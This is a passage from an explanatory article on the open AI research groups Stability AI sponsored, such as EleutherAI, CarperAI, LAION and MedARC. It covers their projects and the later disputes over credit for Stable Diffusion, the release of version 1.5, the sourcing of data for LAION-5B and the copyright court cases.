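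EleutherAI outlasted Mostaque's support. It later won grants from the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race*. As of December 2026, EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it still works mainly through its public Discord server. It builds openly licensed text collections, studies how models learn, and develops safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models. It reports more than 200 papers and 100 million downloads of its models.

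### CarperAI

Louis Castricato founded CarperAI in the spring of 2022. He had been working in a single EleutherAI channel, researching how models learn from people's preferences, and saw that nobody was building an open version of InstructGPT, OpenAI's model for following instructions. In its announcement, CarperAI called itself the newest lab within EleutherAI. EleutherAI later listed Castricato's group among three that had left to start their own organisations. Within about eight months of its founding, CarperAI had 13 full-time staff and more than 40 volunteers. Stability AI gave it free compute.

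CarperAI specialised in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model first learns to predict the next word in ordinary text, which does not make it good at answering requests. In RLHF, people compare several of its answers to the same request, and a reward model learns to predict which answers they will prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty usually stops the language model from drifting too far from how it originally wrote, since it might otherwise produce odd answers that score well but nobody likes.

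CarperAI's main product, trlX, is a free software library for the last stage of this process. A researcher supplies a language model and a way of scoring its answers, and trlX runs the training across many chips. CarperAI described it as the first public program to do this for models with billions of parameters. The lab also released OpenELM, a library that uses language models to write and gradually improve programs.

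In autumn 2022, a week after releasing trlX, CarperAI promised a large open model trained to follow instructions. EleutherAI and a start-up called Multi were to train it, Scale AI and Humanloop would help collect human feedback, and Hugging Face would host it. No model fitting that description seems to have appeared. The closest was StableVicuna, which a CarperAI researcher trained with trlX and Stability AI released in April 2023. It was a fine-tuned version of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, whose licence ruled out commercial use. Earlier that month, LAION had released its own open chat assistant, OpenAssistant, with training data from more than 13,500 volunteers.

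The library, trlX, outlasted the lab's plans. Castricato and his co-authors presented it at a leading language-processing conference in 2023, and *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites it. By 2024 Castricato had founded Synth Labs, a start-up making artificial training data, and had returned to EleutherAI as a researcher, according to Interconnects.

Volunteers could have written much of trlX without Mostaque, but they needed a large cluster to test it on models of that size. Open tools for RLHF would have arrived soon anyway. The survey also cites OpenRLHF, another free RLHF library. Stability AI's support probably mattered most in 2022, when few people outside the big companies could try RLHF on a large model.

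### Harmonai

Harmonai was more closely tied to Stability AI than the other groups were, and its founder, Zach Evans, worked for the company. In autumn 2022 Harmonai released Dance Diffusion, an open model that generates short clips of sound. The model learns to remove noise that has been added to recordings. It can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until a new sound emerges. Users chose a version trained on a certain kind of recording, or trained the model further on their own recordings. They could not describe the music they wanted in words.

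Much of this work led to a commercial product. In September 2023 Stability AI launched Stable Audio, which Evans and his colleagues had developed to make music from written descriptions. The company trained it on a licensed commercial music library, sold subscriptions and kept the weights private. In June 2024 Stability AI published the weights of a more limited model, Stable Audio Open, trained on recordings whose makers had allowed reuse. Dance Diffusion was small enough that hobbyists might have made something similar without a patron, but Stable Audio was Stability AI's own project and would not have existed without the company.

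### MedARC

EleutherAI counts Tanishq Abraham's MedARC among the groups that left its server. MedARC's best-known project, the brain-scan work that Scotti led, began on LAION's server, which already had a channel for the subject when Scotti arrived. The two facts are compatible because many people belonged to several of these communities.

The project became MindEye. It used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public set of brain scans from eight people who each looked at thousands of photographs over 30 to 40 hours. The scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen, which roughly indicate the active parts of the brain. MindEye translated these patterns into the lists of numbers that CLIP produces for pictures. One part of the system used the numbers to pick out the photograph the person had seen, and another passed them to an image generator, which produced its own version.

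The 2023 study covered the four people who had completed every session. MindEye identified the right photograph among 300 candidates more than 90% of the time, compared with 1 in 300 for random guessing. The images it produced are harder to judge, because an image generator adds plausible detail that may not come from the brain scan.

The first MindEye needed a separate model for each person, trained on dozens of hours of scans. MindEye2, from 2024, was trained on scans from seven people and then needed only about an hour of scans from an eighth. This makes the method more practical for patients, who could rarely spend 40 hours in a scanner. MindEye2 produced its images with a modified version of SDXL, one of Stability AI's image generators.

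Leading machine-learning conferences accepted both studies. The first might well have happened in some form without Stability AI, since the scans were public and Scotti already had a post at Princeton and a team of volunteers. But Scotti stresses that the team trained large networks on many chips and that he learned much more than he would have alone. MindEye2 owed more to the company, which by then was paying him to lead this research full-time. In 2025, after leaving Stability AI, Scotti and Abraham founded Sophont, a company that builds open medical models.

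### OpenBioML and OpenFold

OpenBioML began as an offshoot Discord server for people who wanted to reproduce AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They built on work by the programmers Phil Wang and Eric Alcaide. EleutherAI describes the server as a meeting place for open AI developers and biologists. Stability AI gave OpenBioML free compute.

OpenFold is the best-known result from this circle, but its link to Mostaque is weak. A group at Columbia University led the project, which retrained AlphaFold2 from scratch and published the code and weights. DeepMind had not released its training code, so outsiders could not otherwise study how the system learned. EleutherAI says it played "a minor role", mostly by helping with compute, advising on how to run large clusters and helping analyze what the model had learned. It also cites the project as evidence that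 sponsoring fairly small training runs can have a large effect. OpenFold would almost certainly have existed without Mostaque, though perhaps with fewer experiments.

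## Disputes over credit and control

A group at Columbia University led OpenFold, but Mostaque told No Priors in February 2023 that "we are one of the key drivers of OpenFold". He often said "we" about work that several groups had done, and listeners could not easily tell whether he meant his company or everyone it had helped. Researchers minded this most with Stable Diffusion, which had brought Stability AI its fame and its investors.

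### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion uses a method called latent diffusion. Many earlier diffusion models removed noise from the full-sized picture, which takes a lot of computation. A latent diffusion model removes noise from a small, compressed version of the picture, then expands the result. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann et al., 2022) introduced the method. Four of its five authors belonged to CompVis, Björn Ommer's research group, which had moved from Heidelberg University to LMU Munich. The fifth, Patrick Esser, worked for Runway, a start-up that makes AI video tools. None listed Stability AI as an employer.

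The method still needed a large training run on a large set of pictures. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* of August 2022, Esser and Robin Rombach, the first author of the paper, led this work. The contributions were roughly these:

| Contributor | Part in Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|
| CompVis group, LMU Munich | Developed latent diffusion with Esser; Rombach jointly led the project |
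| Runway | Employed Esser, the other leader |
| Stability AI | Supplied the cluster and help from its own image researchers |
| LAION | Supplied the captioned pictures |
| EleutherAI | Gave support through its community |

The groups overlapped. Stability AI also credited the ideas of Katherine Crowson, whom it called its lead generative AI developer, but she had made an important advance earlier in EleutherAI's community. In July 2021 OpenAI released image models that it considered safe because they could draw only a fixed set of categories. Six days later, according to EleutherAI, Crowson had found a way to steer them with written descriptions, using CLIP.

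Stability AI's main contribution was computing power. The company wrote that the model had trained on its 4,000-chip cluster over the previous month. The core run of 150,000 GPU-hours would have used only about 5% of the cluster's capacity that month, and was worth about $350,000 at $2.35 per GPU-hour.

In autumn 2022 The Information reported that Mostaque had "kicked up a dust storm" among other AI start-ups by how he described Stability AI's role in developing an image model. Credit for the model was worth a lot of money then. The company had raised $100 million in two months, and two people told the publication that Mostaque had talked to investors about raising another $1 billion. He replied that he was "not raising".

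Forbes made the complaint in more detail in June 2023, after interviewing more than 30 people. According to PetaPixel's summary of the article, Mostaque had put out press releases that did not mention where the program came from. Ommer told Forbes that as far as he knew Stability AI "did not even know about this thing when we created it". He added that a company with a large press department "can rebrand history in your interest". Mostaque answered that Stability AI had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator on the first release, alongside Runway and the Munich group.

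The record mostly supports Mostaque on this point. The launch announcement named Esser and Rombach first. In November 2022 he told Weights & Biases that they were the two lead authors, that they had chosen the name Stable Diffusion themselves, and that his company was "a catalyst in the community". He said that people get sad when nobody defines who made what, and that "attribution should be given". In another interview, on swyx backup pod, he said that the Munich laboratory had led the work. But the company's wording became vaguer. In May 2023 Stability AI (2023) told the United States House of Representatives that it had "collaborated with research partners" to release the model, without naming them in that passage. In *Celebrating one year of Stable Diffusion* (2023), Stability AI said it had "co-released" the model alongside the researchers who had led the project.

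Ommer and Mostaque also meant different things by "Stable Diffusion." Ommer's laboratory uses it as another name for latent diffusion, which the laboratory developed without Stability AI. Mostaque meant the model released in August 2022, which the company had helped with throughout its training. Rombach later joined Stability AI, so the company could fairly say that one of the inventors worked there, but not that it had invented the method.

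Mostaque has a weaker defence over Midjourney. According to Forbes, his presentations to investors claimed that Stability AI had "co-created" Midjourney and "organized" its user community. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said that Mostaque's only contribution was a "very small" donation. Mostaque replied that the two companies had discussed creating products together and that he had always listed Midjourney as independent. Those discussions don't show that Stability AI co-created Midjourney, and on swyx backup pod Mostaque said only that "we just gave grants for the beta".

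### The Summit grant

When Mostaque told No Priors in February 2023 that "we just got" a grant of seven million hours on Summit, his "we" could mislead without being simply false. He offered the grant as an example of why his network had more compute than Microsoft or Google.

Biderman had announced a very similar grant in *INCITE 2023 Award*. INCITE is a United States government programme that gives researchers time on some of the country's largest computers. EleutherAI, LAION and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, won 5.94 million hours on Summit's V100 chips. Biderman thanked ten people for their work on the proposal, including Sergey Panitkin of Stability AI and researchers at IBM and the Tokyo Institute of Technology.

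These are probably the same grant, since the machine, period and rough size match. If so, Mostaque rounded the figure up by almost a fifth and left out the three organisations that had won the grant. He could reply that Stability AI supported two of them and that one of its employees had helped. He was also used to speaking for the communities, and on swyx backup pod he described EleutherAI as a community "that we kind of helped run". But an investor who heard the interview would have thought Stability AI had won the computing time.

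The grant was also smaller than it sounded. At top speed, an A100 is about two and a half times as fast as a V100, so the 5.94 million V100 hours equaled about 2.4 million A100 hours, which Stability AI's cluster could supply in 25 days. The grant was very large for non-profit researchers, but it did not put anyone ahead of Microsoft.

### Who could release version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face's website, and Stability AI asked for its removal. Hugging Face employee julien-c wrote in *Legal issue(s)* that Stability AI had called the upload "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). He did not know what the two companies had agreed, so he flagged the page as disputed and asked both to explain themselves publicly.

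Runway's chief executive wrote that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, that the new version continued their published research, and that Runway had not breached anyone's rights. He ended, "we thank Stability AI for the compute donation to retrain the original model." By calling it a donation, he implied that Stability AI had paid for the chips without gaining any say over the result. Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the discussion, in which the company had never set out its case.

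One user argued that Stability AI could not have won anyway. Version 1.5 was made by further training earlier versions, whose licence let anyone modify and distribute them. The licence is a good reason to think people could share the file once Runway had published it. It does not settle whether Runway was free to publish first, because two partners can agree to hold back a model that the licence would let them release. Neither company described such an agreement.

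Several users suspected that Stability AI wanted to make the model safer before releasing it. Mostaque came closest to explaining himself a few weeks later, when he told Weights & Biases that joint projects needed more structure, so that everyone would know when a model was due out and how ethical concerns would be handled. The worry about safety was reasonable, since IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes version 1.5 as "particularly implicated" in the making of child abuse images. But version 1.4, with its removable safety filter, was already public, so delaying the next version would probably have prevented little. IEEE Spectrum also attributes version 1.5 to Runway, "with funding from Stability AI", so Runway was blamed for the model after winning the argument over whose it was.

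Mostaque's loose terms for compute made such a dispute likely, whatever the two companies had agreed. The terms were generous, but they gave him weak grounds to object when a partner published something too early.

### Hiring and the influence of donors

Stability AI affected the communities much more by hiring their members. EleutherAI writes that the company "scooped up" most of its people with experience in text-to-image models. These hires could still publish their work, and some, including Crowson, kept collaborating with EleutherAI, but image research gradually moved off the group's server. Other leading members were leaving too, and EleutherAI describes a vicious circle in which people left for more active places, making the server even quieter.

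Stability AI then helped to repair the damage by supporting a revival from August 2022, during which Biderman persuaded Crowson to run an image project on the server again. It would be unfair to blame Mostaque for offering volunteers a salary, but a community that loses its specialists to its patron is less able to carry on if the patron goes bankrupt.

LAION lost two researchers to Stability AI, but LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, remained a schoolteacher. He told Bloomberg, in a story that Gulf News reprinted, that he had turned down offers from many kinds of companies "because I wanted this to stay independent". He had also made no money from LAION. This protected him from a conflict of interest, though LAION still depended on chips owned by others.

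A more general worry is that donors steer research without giving orders, because researchers learn which proposals get funded. Mostaque acknowledged a tension between "our business side versus the broader side", and said on the No Priors podcast that he was trying to be "Switzerland in the middle of all of this". Stability AI's preference for profitable fields such as images and sound conflicted with that aim of neutrality.

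When EleutherAI became an institute in March 2023, Biderman answered this worry by saying that having several donors protected its independence, because it could refuse one donor's demands and carry on with money from the others. This was enough for EleutherAI to outlast Stability AI's free cluster. Having several donors gives less protection against wishes they all share, and several of EleutherAI's early backers were companies that stood to gain from open models.

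There is little sign that donors changed EleutherAI's language research. The group had a good reason of its own when it turned from building large models to studying how models learn. By the end of 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B had slipped from first place to a tie for sixth among freely available language models, so researchers no longer needed EleutherAI to build such models. Stability AI had no obvious commercial interest in the new work. Its influence was strongest in image research, where it came from employing researchers.

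### The charge of data laundering

In autumn 2022 the writer and programmer Andy Baio made the more serious accusation, in *AI Data Laundering*, that companies were using academics and non-profit groups to obtain data they could not safely collect themselves. He described a company paying such a group to gather copyrighted pictures or train a model on them, then building a product on the result, which the group had published under an open licence. Because the data was collected as non-commercial research, which the law often treats more leniently, companies could "avoid accountability and potential legal liability", Baio wrote in a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *What We’re Reading* (2022). He accepted that nobody yet knew whether training on copyrighted work was illegal.

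This account of what Mostaque intended does not fit the order of events well. LAION's volunteers had published their first large dataset, for their own reasons, before he approached them. According to German court records, the downloads for LAION-5B took place in the second half of 2021. Mostaque may have been helping by then, since he told Weights & Biases that Stability AI had properly got going around November 2021, but others had designed the project. Google also used LAION's data for its image generators Imagen and Parti. Any company could benefit from the dataset without paying LAION.

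Baio's argument is stronger as a description of the result. Stability AI gave LAION some compute and got to use a dataset it had not had to collect or check. The argument fits the training less well. Stable Diffusion was trained on Stability AI's own cluster, and a Runway employee was one of the project's two leaders, so nobody could pass the training off as purely academic work.

Schuhmann thought that anything freely available online was acceptable to use, and that the greater danger was regulation that only large companies could afford to follow. Abeba Birhane, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation who has studied LAION, saw "a sense of entitlement" in a field that assumed it did not need anyone's consent. LAION offered a form for people who wanted their pictures removed, but they would first have to find out that they were among 5.85 billion entries.

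### Harmful images in LAION-5B

Before assembling the dataset, Schuhmann consulted lawyers and ran an automated filter for illegal content. When Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the dataset contained child nudity, he said he did not know of any and would remove such links immediately if somebody told him about them. He acknowledged he had not reviewed the data in great depth.

After the Stanford findings of December 2023, LAION withdrew the whole dataset. Its cleaned version left out 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. This was a better response than Schuhmann's promise to delete links on request, but people had already downloaded the old version thousands of times.

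The episode counts both for and against Baio. The Stanford researchers could find the images because LAION had published its list. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done the same for DALL-E 2, because OpenAI kept its data secret, so LAION was more accountable in that respect. But a few volunteers could not check billions of pictures. Stability AI profited from their work and could have paid for a proper check, since it could spend $99 million on compute in a year, but it did not do so. It told Bloomberg that it had trained on a selected part of the dataset and had tried to remove adult content with LAION's own filter. Google had also trained Imagen on LAION's data, but decided not to release the model because of the biases that such data can create.

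### The court cases

Rights holders have sued AI companies, although Baio expected non-profit groups to shield those companies from legal trouble. Getty Images, a picture agency, accused Stability AI of training on 12 million of its photographs, which Getty said LAION had scraped. A group of artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney. In July 2026 a car photography company, Evox Productions, sued Stability AI, Runway and the art website DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

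Getty lost its copyright case against Stability AI in the High Court in London in 2025 and took it to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* explains. During the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about the training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. The judge then ruled, without relying on LAION's non-profit status, that the model was not an infringing copy, because it does not store the photographs.

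The status did matter in Germany, where a photographer sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock agency's website. He lost in Hamburg in September 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. According to CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated court press release, the appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but found that two exceptions in German copyright law allowed it.

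One exception lets anyone copy works that are lawfully available online to analyse them automatically, unless the owner has forbidden this in machine-readable form. Checking whether a picture matches its caption counts as analysis. The agency's ban on automated access was written in ordinary prose, and the photographer had not shown that software could read such a ban in 2021. The other exception covers non-commercial research organisations. The judges held that LAION was one, even though commercial companies could also use the dataset.

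This last finding gives companies less protection than it seems to, although it appears to approve the practice Baio described. The first exception applies to companies too, so by the same reasoning Stability AI could have made the dataset itself. LAION-5B contains only links, so anyone training a model on it has to download the pictures again, and LAION's research exception does not cover a company's copies. Non-profit status could become more valuable as more websites adopt machine-readable bans, because websites cannot opt out of the research exception. Even then, a company using a non-profit's dataset would still have no permission to copy the pictures it lists.

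The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the photographer's appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, which means analysing large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. According to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge agreed that the download was a copy and stressed that the case concerned only the making of the dataset, not any later training on it. The court may have to refer questions about European law to the European Court of Justice before ruling. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the decision date.
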